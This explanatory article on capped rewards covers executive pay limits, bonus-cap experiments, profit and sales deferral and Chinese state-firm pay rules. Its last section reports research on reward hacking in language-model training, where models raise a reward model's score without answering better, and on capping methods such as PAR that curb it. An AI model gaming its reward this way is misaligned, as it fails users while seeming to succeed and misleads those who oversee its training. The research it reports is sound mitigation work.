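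b = k² / (cρσ² + k²(1 − 2τ))

Here k is how much the executive's effort adds to value, c is how burdensome the effort is, ρ is the executive's dislike of risk and σ² is the uncertainty in the company's value. The tax rate τ enters the formula only if performance pay is deductible. With k, c, ρ and σ² all equal to 1 and a tax rate of 35%, the executive's share b is 0.77 with the deduction and 0.50 without it. If the executive could earn 1 elsewhere, the salary is 1 either way, but performance pay drops from 0.59 to 0.25. The executive accepts lower total pay because they put in less effort and bear less risk. The example shows why a company need not replace lost performance pay with salary, although these shares are far too large for a real company.

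### Why the two studies disagree

Albuquerque and colleagues found similar but smaller effects using only one year on either side of the reform, so the longer period does not fully explain the disagreement. The choice of comparison group explains more of it. De Simone and colleagues averaged over all companies with an early financial year, including those with little performance pay to lose. Companies in their comparison group also knew that the rule was coming and might have adjusted early. To check for this, De Simone and colleagues looked at the affected companies alone and still found no change.

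The design based on exposure has a different weakness. Executives with unusually high performance pay in one period tend to have less unusual pay in the next, regardless of tax changes. Hall and Liebman found a version of this problem in their data, where lower salaries were already growing faster before 1993. Comparing chief executives with their colleagues accounts for shocks that affect the whole company, but not for a chief executive's own pay returning to normal.

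A third comparison, by Albuquerque and colleagues, addresses this objection better. It matched US companies with foreign ones of similar size in the same industry, so high past pay did not determine which group a company belonged to. Performance pay at the US companies still fell relative to the foreign ones, while other pay did not clearly change. The foreign sample was fairly small (203 companies before matching), and a comparison between countries cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the United States. Even so, the result makes it likely that the exemption had supported some performance pay, though the 33% figure may be too high.

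Once the exemption was gone, companies also had less reason to label an award as performance pay, so a database might show a decline in performance pay when only the labels had changed. Albuquerque and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second database, counting all shares, options and plan-based bonuses as performance pay, and found similar results.

Pay tied to long-term goals and share prices fell more than pay tied to goals of a year or less, which is not what the House committee would have wanted. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that boards chose to cut the parts of pay that chief executives controlled least.

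The reform also seems to have affected who ran these companies. The companies more exposed to it became 2.5 percentage points more likely to change chief executive in a given year if their shares had done well before the reform, and 3.5 points less likely if their shares had done less well. The average rate was 10.3%. The extra departures were mostly voluntary and occurred in states that enforce non-compete agreements weakly, where executives can more easily leave for a competitor. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that some companies could no longer afford their most able executives. However, a high share return is a rough measure of ability, and the result was weaker when they used return on assets.

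Investors appear to have expected shareholders to lose about as much as the extra tax, with little further damage from worse incentives or weaker executives. When the House published the bill, companies with more performance pay had slightly lower share returns, equivalent to about $22 million for a median company with performance pay one standard deviation above the average. Albuquerque and colleagues estimate that the average company would pay about $1.5 million a year in extra tax, which has a present value of roughly $19 million.

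### Moving income to another year

A tax change with a known start date also gives people a reason to move income across that date. In 2017 the bank Cathay General Bancorp paid its top executives part of their long-term awards as immediate bonuses to increase its deductions before the new rules began.

The best-known example concerns the tax that executives themselves pay. In 1993 the top federal rate of personal income tax rose from 31% to 39.6%. Executives owe tax on the gain from most options only when they exercise them, and they can choose when to do so. Exercising in December 1992 instead of January 1993 therefore saved $86,000 on each $1 million of gain. The press reported that Michael Eisner of Disney and other chief executives did this. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 2000 that the shift of option exercises from 1993 into 1992 was very large and that the tax rise had caused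 it.

Hall and Liebman reproduced the 1993 result with their own data, but found no such shift around either of the 1980s tax reforms. They also attributed much of the 1992 surge to the stock market, which had risen strongly and left executives with large gains to collect. Some executives clearly did move income for tax reasons, but fewer than the size of the surge suggests.

Banks could similarly try to avoid Britain's temporary tax on bank bonuses by delaying payment, although the rules covered some arrangements to pay later. From December 2009 to early April 2010, banks owed a 50% tax on the part of any bonus above £25,000, on top of the income tax the employee paid. A bonus of £1,025,000 therefore cost the bank another £500,000. Regular salary was exempt, so banks could in principle raise salaries instead, but a permanent raise is an expensive way to avoid a four-month tax.

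### What the exemption did, and what closing it left open

An exemption turns a limit on pay into a difference in cost between exempt and non-exempt pay. How much pay shifts to exempt forms depends on the size of that difference and how easily pay can qualify. Under Section 162(m), the difference was large and qualifying was easy, but less pay shifted than those two facts would suggest, because much of executives' pay was already exempt or could become exempt with a shareholder vote. The exemption still protected the largest pay packages from the tax penalty. Between 1994 and 2016, chief executives' average salary grew by 3% a year and their total pay by 9%.

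Closing the exemption removed the tax advantage of performance pay, so companies had to decide whether expensive packages were worth their full cost. Performance pay at affected companies probably fell relative to comparable companies, which suggests that some packages were not. Most companies still paid far more than the limit. The Tax Adviser describes a technology company that paid six top executives $231 million in total. Under the new rules it could deduct only $6 million of that, losing more than $47 million in tax savings. A penalty of that size raises revenue, but Doran objects that shareholders and ordinary employees bear it.

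The limit also still covers only some executives. According to Plante Moran's *IRC 162(m) changes in compensation deductibility will affect tax returns* (2026), it applies to the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the next three highest-paid officers, who remain subject to it even if they later become consultants or directors. This gives companies a reason to keep new people off the list. In an example from The Tax Adviser, executive A is about to enter the top three by earning $10,000 more than B, who is already covered for life. The company keeps A's pay deductible by raising B's bonus by $10,001.

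Congress has widened the coverage twice more. A 2021 law adds the next five highest-paid employees from 2027. BDO's *Publicly Traded Companies’ Deduction Limit* notes that these employees will not be covered for life. If one drops out of the group, their pay becomes fully deductible again unless another part of the rule applies. A 2025 law took effect for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *OBBBA Impacts on Executive Compensation*, the limit now applies across a public company's whole "controlled group", a wider set of related businesses than before.

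The members of the group share a single $1 million deduction limit in proportion to what each pays, according to A&O Shearman's *Executive compensation and employee benefits provisions of the budget reconciliation bill*. If a parent company pays an executive $3 million and a related business pays the same person $1 million, the parent can deduct $750,000 and the related business $250,000. Before the change, a related business outside the earlier, narrower group could have deducted its payment separately.

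The limit does not cover private companies without publicly traded debt or investment funds that are not publicly traded. An executive can still move to one of them, and Albuquerque and colleagues use this kind of departure to explain the rise in turnover.

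## How do the people under a cap change their own behaviour?

A cap can change what people do even if nobody rewrites their contract. In laboratory experiments, people with a capped bonus took less risk, but much of the effect disappeared when they had to reach a high target or beat their peers. Outside the laboratory, managers appear to have moved profit into later years, sales staff delayed sales, and executives of Chinese state firms may have spent more on perks.

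### Choosing investments in the laboratory

Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?*, randomly assigned 173 people to one of three kinds of bonus. Most came from a university's research pool and master's courses. Each person chose one of six assets for a fictional bank to invest in. One asset had the highest average return, three were safer than that one and two were riskier.

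The first group earned £1 in cash for each £1 million the asset returned and nothing if the asset made a loss. The second group had the same bonus, capped at £4. The third group faced malus, meaning they lost the bonus if the asset failed the following year.

Participants had earlier chosen an asset for an imaginary inheritance, with no bonus. The uncapped group took more risk for the bank than it had with the inheritance, but this comparison is imperfect because only the choice for the bank involved real money. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random. Those with a cap or malus chose high-risk assets less often than those with neither.

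The researchers then made every bonus conditional on the asset returning at least £5 million. All three groups moved towards riskier assets. The average variance of the chosen asset, a measure of its risk, rose by 8.5 on a scale from 0 to about 28. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant, but with fewer than 60 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

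An example shows why a target can undo a cap. One of the six options was a steady asset with an 85% chance of returning £2 million and a 15% chance of losing £1 million. An invented gamble, for comparison, has a 30% chance of returning £10 million and a 70% chance of losing £4 million. On average, the steady asset earns the bank £1.55 million and the gamble earns it £0.2 million. The table shows the participant's average bonus.

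| Bonus rule | Steady asset | Gamble | Steady asset, £5m target | Gamble, £5m target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £1.70 | £3.00 | £0 | £3.00 |
| Capped at £4 | £1.70 | £1.20 | £0 | £1.20 |
| Malus | £1.45 | £0.90 | £0 | £0.90 |

Without a target, the cap and malus both make the steady asset the better choice. With a target, the steady asset can never earn a bonus, so the gamble is worth taking even for a much smaller reward. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues advise regulators to examine the whole pay structure, because a bank could use targets to encourage risk while complying with the rules on bonuses.

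### Effort spent looking for better projects

Harris and colleagues also measured effort by counting the sums that each person attempted. Participants could reveal up to 24 extra assets, one for each correct answer, by doing five-digit additions and subtractions by hand.

| Bonus group | Mean sums attempted | Median | Attempted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 11.5 | 9 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 6 | 19.3% |
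| Malus | 10.3 | 9 | 6.8% |

A cap makes searching less worthwhile because finding an exceptional asset no longer brings an exceptional bonus. Malus, by contrast, leaves the largest possible bonus unchanged. The evidence that caps reduce searching is weaker than the evidence on risk. In the capped group, 11 of 57 people attempted nothing, compared with 5 of 57 in the proportional group, a gap that could be due to chance.

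The experiment offered no other paid task, so any lost effort did not go into other work, as the multitask model predicts when nothing else is rewarded. Harris and colleagues point out that bankers who search less carefully could end up with worse projects, which might make a bank riskier.

### Competing with peers

Banks often judge staff against each other. *Does bonus cap curb risk taking?* (Harris, Tanaka and Soane, 2020) uses an experiment with 253 participants to test how this changes the effect of a cap. Some participants' bonuses depended only on their own investment results, while others' depended on how their results compared with those of their peers.

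People took more risk when they were competing. A cap and a malus both reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended on a person's own results, but had a much weaker effect when the bonus depended on beating others. The likely reason, as with the target, is that a participant who expects a rival to do well gains little from a safe, moderate return, however small the prize for winning.

The cap in this experiment limited total pay as well as the ratio of bonus to fixed pay. The EU rule limits only the ratio, and banks responded by raising fixed pay, but the participants' fixed pay was not raised. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take less risk when a cap reduces what they can earn from success, but not that the EU rule has this effect. It also did not test the possibility, raised by Colonnello and colleagues, that a higher salary leads bankers to take more risk by insuring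 them against failure.

The stakes were also far lower than a banker's. Participants in the 2018 experiment took home £19.46 on average, including £10 for taking part.

A market may not become calmer even if individuals take less risk. In *Compensation Schemes, Liquidity Provision, and Asset Prices*, Baghestanian, Gortner and Massenot (2015) capped traders' bonuses in an experimental market and found no major effect on asset prices. If anything, the cap slightly increased price bubbles by drawing more money into the market. Making traders liable for losses seemed more effective.

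### Profit held over to a later year

A manager whose bonus has reached its ceiling can gain by reporting some of this year's profit next year. Suppose a company puts 2% of profit above $100 million into a bonus pool, but ignores profit above $200 million. Without any delay, it would report $230 million this year and $150 million next year, and put $2 million and then $1 million into the pool. If the managers delay $30 million of profit, the company reports $200 million and $180 million instead. The pool still receives $2 million this year but gets $1.6 million next year, so the managers gain $600,000 even though the company's total profit is the same.

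Healy (1984; journal version 1985), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, looked for this behaviour at 94 of the largest US industrial companies, using bonus contracts from 1930 to 1980. Of the 1,527 yearly observations, 447 involved a ceiling. Healy measured accruals, the accounting adjustments that make reported profit differ from the cash a business generates. Managers control some of these, for example by delaying a delivery from December to January so that the sale counts in the new year.

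In years when the ceiling applied, accruals reduced reported profit more often than in years when managers could still increase their bonuses. But this could happen without any manipulation. An unexpected surge in demand reduces inventory, which lowers accruals, and brings in cash. Healy identified years above the ceiling by their high cash flow, so years with such a surge would tend to fall into that group.

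In a better test, Healy sorted the years into ten bands by cash flow and compared companies with and without a ceiling within each band. In nine of the ten, average accruals were lower at companies that had hit a ceiling than at companies that had none. Companies that had a ceiling but had not reached it had higher accruals than companies without one, again in nine bands. These higher accruals would be expected if managers were reporting profit they had delayed earlier.

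Healy inferred managers' decisions to delay profit from total accruals, many of which accounting rules require, because he never observed the decisions themselves. Voluntary changes in accounting methods are easier to observe, but they did not follow the predicted pattern. Healy suggests that managers find it burdensome to switch methods back and forth, whereas they can adjust accruals every year.

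Later research has produced mixed results. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (2026) reports that in 1995 Holthausen and colleagues could not replicate all of Healy's findings, and that Gaver and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The main dispute is about the bottom of the bonus scale, where Healy found that managers with no hope of a bonus made a bad year look worse. Holthausen and colleagues did find that managers held profit down at the ceiling.

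Gaver and colleagues' results suggest instead that managers smooth profit, holding some back in good years to report in bad ones. At the ceiling, both smoothing and bonus-seeking would lead managers to hold profit back. Healy's comparison of companies with and without bonus ceilings, matched for similar cash flow, helps to distinguish the two motives, because managers who smooth profit should do so whether or not their bonus has a ceiling. The comparison would be misleading only if companies with ceilings differed in some other relevant way. Healy found no difference in their debt, value or market risk, but considered this weak evidence.

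Some managers could also raise the ceiling itself. Gulf Oil's 1980 plan limited the bonus pool to 10% of the company's dividends, so an extra $50 million of dividends would have allowed another $5 million of bonuses. Healy notes that such ceilings give managers a reason to pay higher dividends.

### Sales held over to the next period

Sales staff whose pay is capped can delay sales. Nair and Misra (2010), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, studied a large US contact lens manufacturer whose pay plan included a sales quota that staff had to reach and a ceiling on their pay. Chicago Booth, a business school, reports that staff eased off towards the end of a sales period if they were close to the ceiling or too far below the quota. The pattern was so regular that the researchers could accurately predict a person's remaining sales. The company also used past sales to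 set future targets, which gave staff another reason not to sell too much at once.

The researchers had detailed sales and pay records for each person but could not observe effort, so they inferred it with a mathematical model. Price promotions could have produced similar peaks and troughs in sales, but managers told them that prices had not changed and there had been no extra promotions.

The company introduced a new plan without quotas or a ceiling at the start of 2009. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. If staff had only been moving sales between periods, the new plan would have changed the timing of sales but not the yearly total. The increase suggests that they had also been selling less than they could.

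The whole sales force changed plans at once, so there was no comparison group, and something else could have raised revenue. The researchers think the true effect may be larger than 9%, because a recession was reducing demand at the time. Even so, the result does not isolate the effect of the ceiling, because the new plan removed two problems together. According to Rigoglioso (2011), staff who had already met their quota had a reason to postpone further sales, and those with no chance of meeting it had a reason to postpone effort.

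Shorter sales periods leave less time to coast, but they can also hurt profits. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* reports a field experiment that replaced monthly quotas with daily ones. Weaker salespeople no longer gave up late in the month, and overall sales performance improved. However, strong salespeople gave up more often early in the month, and staff sold more cheap items and fewer high-margin ones, which reduced profits.

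### Perks and company money at Chinese state firms

In September 2009 the Chinese government limited executive pay at companies controlled by the central government. Basic salary could be up to five times the average employee's pay, or 7.5 times after an adjustment for company type, and a bonus could be up to three times basic salary. Total executive pay could therefore reach 30 times the average employee's pay, far above the actual average of about 13 times, but officials also had to approve the adjustments and bonuses.

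*Restricting CEO pay backfires* (Bae, Gong and Tong, 2023) used difference-in-differences to compare 102 of these companies with 1,212 others between 2005 and 2015. Chief executives' pay at the 102 companies fell by about 16% relative to pay at the others, and became less closely tied to profit. The table shows how the median company changed.

| Median company | Central state, 2009 | 2012 | 2015 | Private, 2009 | 2012 | 2015 |
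|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's pay (thousand yuan) | 535 | 610 | 582 | 340 | 436 | 522 |
| Perk-related spending per executive (thousand yuan) | 1,522 | 2,713 | 1,046 | 712 | 912 | 1,191 |
| Money owed to the company outside normal trade (million yuan) | 42 | 79 | 108 | 18 | 27 | 41 |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | 5.3% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 6.6% |

Bae and colleagues measured perks by adding up spending on travel, entertainment, overseas training, meetings and company cars. After the rule, this spending rose by about 26% per executive relative to the comparison companies. It rose by 36% where chief executives had lost the most pay and by 18% elsewhere, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

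These figures measure perks only indirectly, because they include ordinary business costs and spending by other staff. In 2009 they came to almost three times the chief executive's pay. Only 57 of the 102 central state companies reported the spending separately. The researchers allowed for company size and total wages, but a company that was expanding for other reasons might have spent more on travel.

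The third row of the table shows a proxy for "tunnelling", in which those who control a company divert its money, often through loans to related businesses. It rose by about 26% relative to the comparison companies. But such loans usually benefit the controlling shareholder, which here was the state, so the increase is weak evidence that chief executives were making up for lost pay. The median amount at private companies also more than doubled between 2009 and 2015.

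After the rule, the central state companies' profit margin (profit as a share of sales) fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to the other companies. Bae and colleagues see this as evidence that the rule hurt performance, but they urge caution because the central state companies were already falling behind. Between 2005 and 2009, these companies' margin worsened by about 1.6 points a year relative to the others. If that trend had continued, their average relative margin would have been almost 9 points lower after the rule than before it, more than twice the measured drop.

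The 2008 financial crisis could also explain all these changes. Bae and colleagues reply that profits began to recover before perk spending surged, and that companies hit harder by the crisis did not increase perk spending significantly more than others.

It is also unclear who chose the perks. Officials might have cut executives' pay to satisfy the public while quietly allowing more perks, in which case the state itself would have restructured their pay. Bae and colleagues argue that such a swap should have left performance unchanged, but this relies on their evidence about profits, the weakest part of the study. Departures did not rise unusually after the rule, so few executives seem to have escaped it by changing jobs.

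### A stricter limit, with perks under scrutiny

In late 2012 the Chinese government began an anti-corruption campaign that restricted officials' perks. By 2015 perk-related spending at the median central state company had fallen by about 60%, although pay had barely changed since 2012. Executives who had been using perks to replace lost pay could no longer easily do so.

A stricter pay limit followed in 2015. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *The wages of austerity*, report that top executives' pay at central state companies fell from about 12 times the average employee's pay to 7 or 8 times. This time perks and tunnelling declined. The researchers found other changes relative to private companies:

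- Overtime, estimated from satellite images of activity at night, fell by 5.4%.
- Capital investment fell by 21.7%.
- Acquisitions of unrelated businesses fell by 76.2%.
- The companies' market value relative to their assets fell by 16.2%.
- Turnover of chief executives rose by 35.8%, with high performers especially likely to leave.

Chen and colleagues conclude that executives retreated into a "quiet life", but the anti-corruption campaign could have produced much of the same pattern. Executives who fear investigators have good reason to avoid large acquisitions and investments, whatever their pay. Pay at state companies had also begun to fall relative to pay at private companies before the 2015 rule, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate.

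Other studies of China's pay limits reach different conclusions. *Do all CEO pay regulations hurt firm performance?* finds that limiting pay need not hurt performance if the government also restricts perks and tunnelling. Chen and colleagues also suggest that executives moved some effort into social and environmental projects, but *Catch one and lose another* (2025) finds that companies' social performance declined after a pay limit. The decline was smaller where executives could expect a longer political career, which suggests that the prospect of promotion partly replaced pay as a motive.

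### When a cap has the intended effect

In the laboratory, caps reduced risk-taking when they lowered the reward for a risky success and a safer choice still earned a bonus. They lost much of this effect when a high target removed the bonus for the safer choice, or when competition made that choice less attractive.

The ceilings in Healy's study and at the contact lens company had a different weakness, which was that people could count the same success in a later period. A ceiling on several years' combined results would reduce the incentive to do so. In the earlier example, if the bonus formula applied to both years together, the managers would receive $3.6 million however they divided the profit between the years.

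Whether a change in behaviour is a success also depends on what the principal wanted. A bank regulator might welcome a large fall in unrelated acquisitions, but an employer who pays commission wants more sales and gains little when staff stop selling. Caps are better suited to activities the principal wants less of, provided people cannot replace the lost reward at someone else's expense. Perks may have been such a replacement in China until the government restricted them.

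Besides reducing the reward for winning, as a cap does, a rule can give people a reason to avoid losing. In the 2020 experiment, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that people competing with their peers took less risk when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

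## What happens when an AI system's reward is capped?

Capping an AI system's reward can keep training on a flawed score from ruining the system. In several experiments, language models trained with a bounded reward kept giving good answers, while the same models collapsed when the reward was unbounded. But a cap hides differences between scores above it, and a system can keep changing after its score stops rising.

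### Where the cap applies

Developers can cap the reward for each event, the score of a whole output, or the average score across many outputs. In the table, r is the original reward, B is a ceiling, θ is a target, and r₀ is another reward, such as one for staying close to the starting model.

| Cap | Reward used in training | What happens once the cap binds |
|---|---|---|
| Clip on each event | max(−1, min(1, r)), added up over all events | A bigger event earns nothing extra, but one more event does |
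| Ceiling on a whole output | min(r, B) | All outputs that score above B count the same |
| Target for the average | r₀ + ξ·r, where training adjusts the weight ξ to hold the average of r at θ | Training pushes the average back towards θ |

The weight ξ rises while the average score is below the target and falls while it is above. If ξ becomes negative, training penalizes higher scores.

Suppose a language model writes three answers to a prompt, and they score 3, 5 and 9. Training favours answers that beat the average, which is about 5.7, so it makes only the last one more likely. With a ceiling of 5, the scores become 3, 5 and 5, and training favours the last two answers equally. If all three had scored above 5, they would all count as 5, and training would favour none of them. If 5 is instead a target for the average score, the average is too high, so the weight on the score falls. Once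 that weight drops below zero, training makes the answer that scored 9 less likely.

### Clipping rewards in Atari games

In an early example of capped rewards, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 when training DQN, a system they described in 2015 that learned to play a varied set of Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an earlier paper on the method, gives a technical reason unrelated to cheating: scores vary greatly from game to game, and limiting them made it easier to use the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, for every game. According to the paper, clipping could also hurt performance because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones.

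Suppose an agent has time for either one event worth 100 points or two events worth 1 point each. If each reward is clipped to a maximum of 1, the large event counts as 1 and the two small ones count as 2 in total, so training favours the small ones and the agent gives up 98 points. Clipping limits the reward for each event but not the number of events, so the agent learns to pursue whatever brings rewards most often. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping works well in Atari games but not in general.

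Pop-Art is a method that replaces clipping. It tracks the running average and spread of the values the agent is learning to predict, and rescales those values to a standard range. Whenever the scale changes, it also changes the last layer of the agent's network so that the agent's actual predictions stay the same. A large reward still counts for more than a small one, but it no longer causes a huge training adjustment. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of these adjustments varied between games by a factor of more than a million. With clipping the factor was almost 10,000, and with Pop-Art it was less than 100.

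Removing the clip changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts as worth no more than pellets, although a ghost can be worth 1,600 points. The agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but this safer approach scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score to the agents' short horizon, since both considered only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds, so in that game the cap happened to compensate for another flaw in the set-up.

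The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games. Its median advantage was only 0.4%, but the mean was 34% because it did much better in a few games.

Clipping sometimes helped even after researchers had solved the technical problem. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games and reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without it. This probably reflects how the games award points. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Several later agents instead used a function that compresses large values without making them equal. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant method for unclipped rewards in Atari.

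### Bounding the score of a language model's answers

A reward model's highest scores are often wrong, which gives developers of language models a different reason to cap rewards. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a cap can help. In the paper, reward hacking means that a model earns higher scores without doing the task better.

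In the main experiments, researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, to raise the score that a reward model gave its answers. The reward model was only a rough guide, agreeing with about 70% of the recorded preferences in a test. To measure real quality, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the trained model's answers with those Gemma2-2B gave before this stage of training. The win rate is the share of comparisons the newly trained model wins, with ties counting as half.

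Without a cap, training eventually raised the score while the win rate fell. In one example, a user asked for help comparing the prices of a Caribbean trip and a Las Vegas trip. The model praised the Caribbean's beaches, snorkelling and resorts at length but gave no comparison.

Fu and colleagues first tried simple ceilings, including one that counted no score above 5. Lowering the ceiling reduced the score and raised the win rate. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect. They then developed a smoother cap called Preference As Reward (PAR), which compares an answer's score r with the score of a reference answer from the starting model:

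training reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, is the preference formula behind reward models. The training reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. PAR averages this estimate over ten reference answers by default, although using one worked about as well.

The table shows how much the training reward rises for one more point of score, if the reference answer scores 2.

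| Increase in score | No cap | Ceiling of 5 | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| From 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| From 5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| From 7 to 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |

The curve is steepest at the start of training, when answers resemble the reference answers and higher scores still go with better quality. It then levels off as scores become less reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the win rate followed the reward model's estimated probability up to about 0.8 and then dropped.

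A bounded reward also makes training steadier. The PAR experiments used PPO, an algorithm that relies on a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward an answer will earn. Very large rewards increase the critic's errors, which lead to abrupt changes in the policy. The training curves support this explanation, since the critic's errors were smaller and more stable with PAR. The PAR paper also proves an upper limit on the variance of the total reward, but at the settings used this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain the improvement.

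### Bounded rewards that did not prevent hacking

Reward hacking still occurred with some bounded rewards. A method called Minmax rescales every score to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest scores so far. Its win rate fell when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the data, while PAR's stayed high. Minmax never gives a reward above 1, but each new record score becomes the new 1, so no score is high enough that further increases stop being rewarded.

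A clip based on the running average of scores has the same weakness, and hacking followed there too. The clip cuts off any part of a score more than one standard deviation above the average, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores and does little to restrain the policy. If the average rises from 2 to 6 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the ceiling rises from 3 to 7.

Reward hacking also occurred with a shifted sigmoid, which shows that the curve's position matters as well as its limit. For example, shifting PAR's curve three points to the right would make it steepest where the reward model already assigns a 95% chance that people prefer the answer. Training would then change the AI system slowly at first and fastest where the scores are least reliable.

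When Fu and colleagues used the plain difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score (r − r_ref), which has no upper limit, the results were much worse than with PAR. A sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference answer, also did substantially worse, probably because some prompts receive high scores whatever the answer.

### How far the benefit extends

A later version of the paper tests PAR on four models with a different set of conversations and GPT-5-nano as the judge.

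| Model | Win rate with the original reward | Win rate with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Declines after about 10,000 training steps | Improves steadily |
| Gemma2-9B | Falls to zero after about 2,600 steps | Remains stable |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapses between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps | Stays above 60% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Improves gradually | Improves gradually |

The judge was a language model, GPT-5-nano, so Fu and colleagues also had two of the paper's authors compare 200 pairs of answers by hand. The two raters gave the PAR model win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This supports the overall result, although independent raters would have been more convincing.

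PAR helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that uses no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the original reward. With PAR it also fell, to about 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the original reward did slightly better, with a win rate of 84% against 81% for PAR.

One possible reason is how GRPO calculates its training signals. It takes several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three answers beat the reference by 5, 6 and 7 points, PAR gives them almost identical rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. But dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces signals of about −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0, compared with about −1.2, 0 and 1.2 without PAR. The rescaling therefore restores most of the training pressure that PAR's curve had removed. A hard ceiling would avoid this problem because three answers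 that reached it would have equal rewards and give no signal. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Fu and colleagues' version of PPO also rescales its signals within each batch.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model that training reaches. Its main advantage is that the model stays near its best for longer, so a developer who stops training at the wrong time loses less performance. Direct preference optimization, which learns from the preference data without a reward to cap, ended at about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well above PAR with GRPO.

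A hard ceiling on reward can do worse than no cap. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compares the ceiling min(r, B) with a smooth curve that levels off at B, in methods that use the reward to steer a model as it writes. The ceiling reduced reward hacking, but it scored the best answers no higher than acceptable ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with the original reward. A low ceiling discards useful information if the reward model reliably scores very good answers above good ones, but it loses little if the model's high scores are mostly errors.

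### Holding the score at a target

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to find the score at which overoptimization begins and the reward stops being useful. They called this score the proxy point and tried to hold the average score there.

Researchers trained GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for human judgement, they averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety. When they trained the model on either score alone, this average first rose and then fell.

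Because the two scores were correlated, the best values for them considered together differed from the best value for each one alone. A developer who caps each score in isolation can therefore set both caps at the wrong level.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways to use these values:

- **Hold:** keep both scores at their targets while staying close to the starting model.
- **Reach:** bring both scores up to at least their targets while staying close to the starting model.
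- **Limit:** raise both scores as far as possible without letting either exceed its target.

The rules for holding and reaching the targets gave the best results, and holding was slightly ahead by the end. Both did better than ordinary training on a fixed mix of the two scores. Holding was also more stable than ordinary training when the researchers trained for three times as long. The rule that only limited the scores, which is the closest to an ordinary cap, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because the rule encourages the model to raise a score and then penalises it for doing so.

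The method needs accurate targets. Setting them 10% too low made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower quality, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. Finding the right values took ten earlier training runs and repeated checks against the true measure. Searching for the targets during a single run was also possible, but still required access to the true measure. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts constrained training to GRPO so that a heavier weight on a limit should enforce it more strongly.

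### A steady score with changing quality

A stable proxy score does not guarantee stable quality. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested constrained training on the language model Alpaca-7B. They used a strong reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it as proxies. Constrained training kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the strong model's score continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

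A target for the average reward lets the scores of individual answers vary. A model whose answers all score 5 meets a target of 5, but so does a model that writes nonsense scoring 9 half of the time and poor answers scoring 1 the other half. With a ceiling of 5 on each answer, the second model would average only 3 and miss the target. But a ceiling cannot distinguish between two answers that both score 5, even if one is much better.

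Reward models are especially likely to confuse such answers when the text is unfamiliar. Dai and colleagues found that the smaller model agreed with the stronger one on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers used only words that its training data made plausible in context. Agreement fell to 58.1% for answers that included other words, and these answers became more common as training continued.

This finding limits what constrained training can guarantee, but it does not show that the method fails. Dai and colleagues tested constrained training as a rival to their own method, and the true score may rise as well as fall when it changes. They also constrained only one score, while Moskovitz and colleagues constrained two at once, which probably leaves the policy less room to change.

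### Drift and circumvention

Once a reward is flat, other parts of the training process, such as a second reward, can still change the policy. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments, the rule that only required each score to reach its target allowed the purpose score to keep rising past its target. They had warned that this could happen as training continued to raise the other score, and they suggest that the overshoot slightly reduced the final quality.

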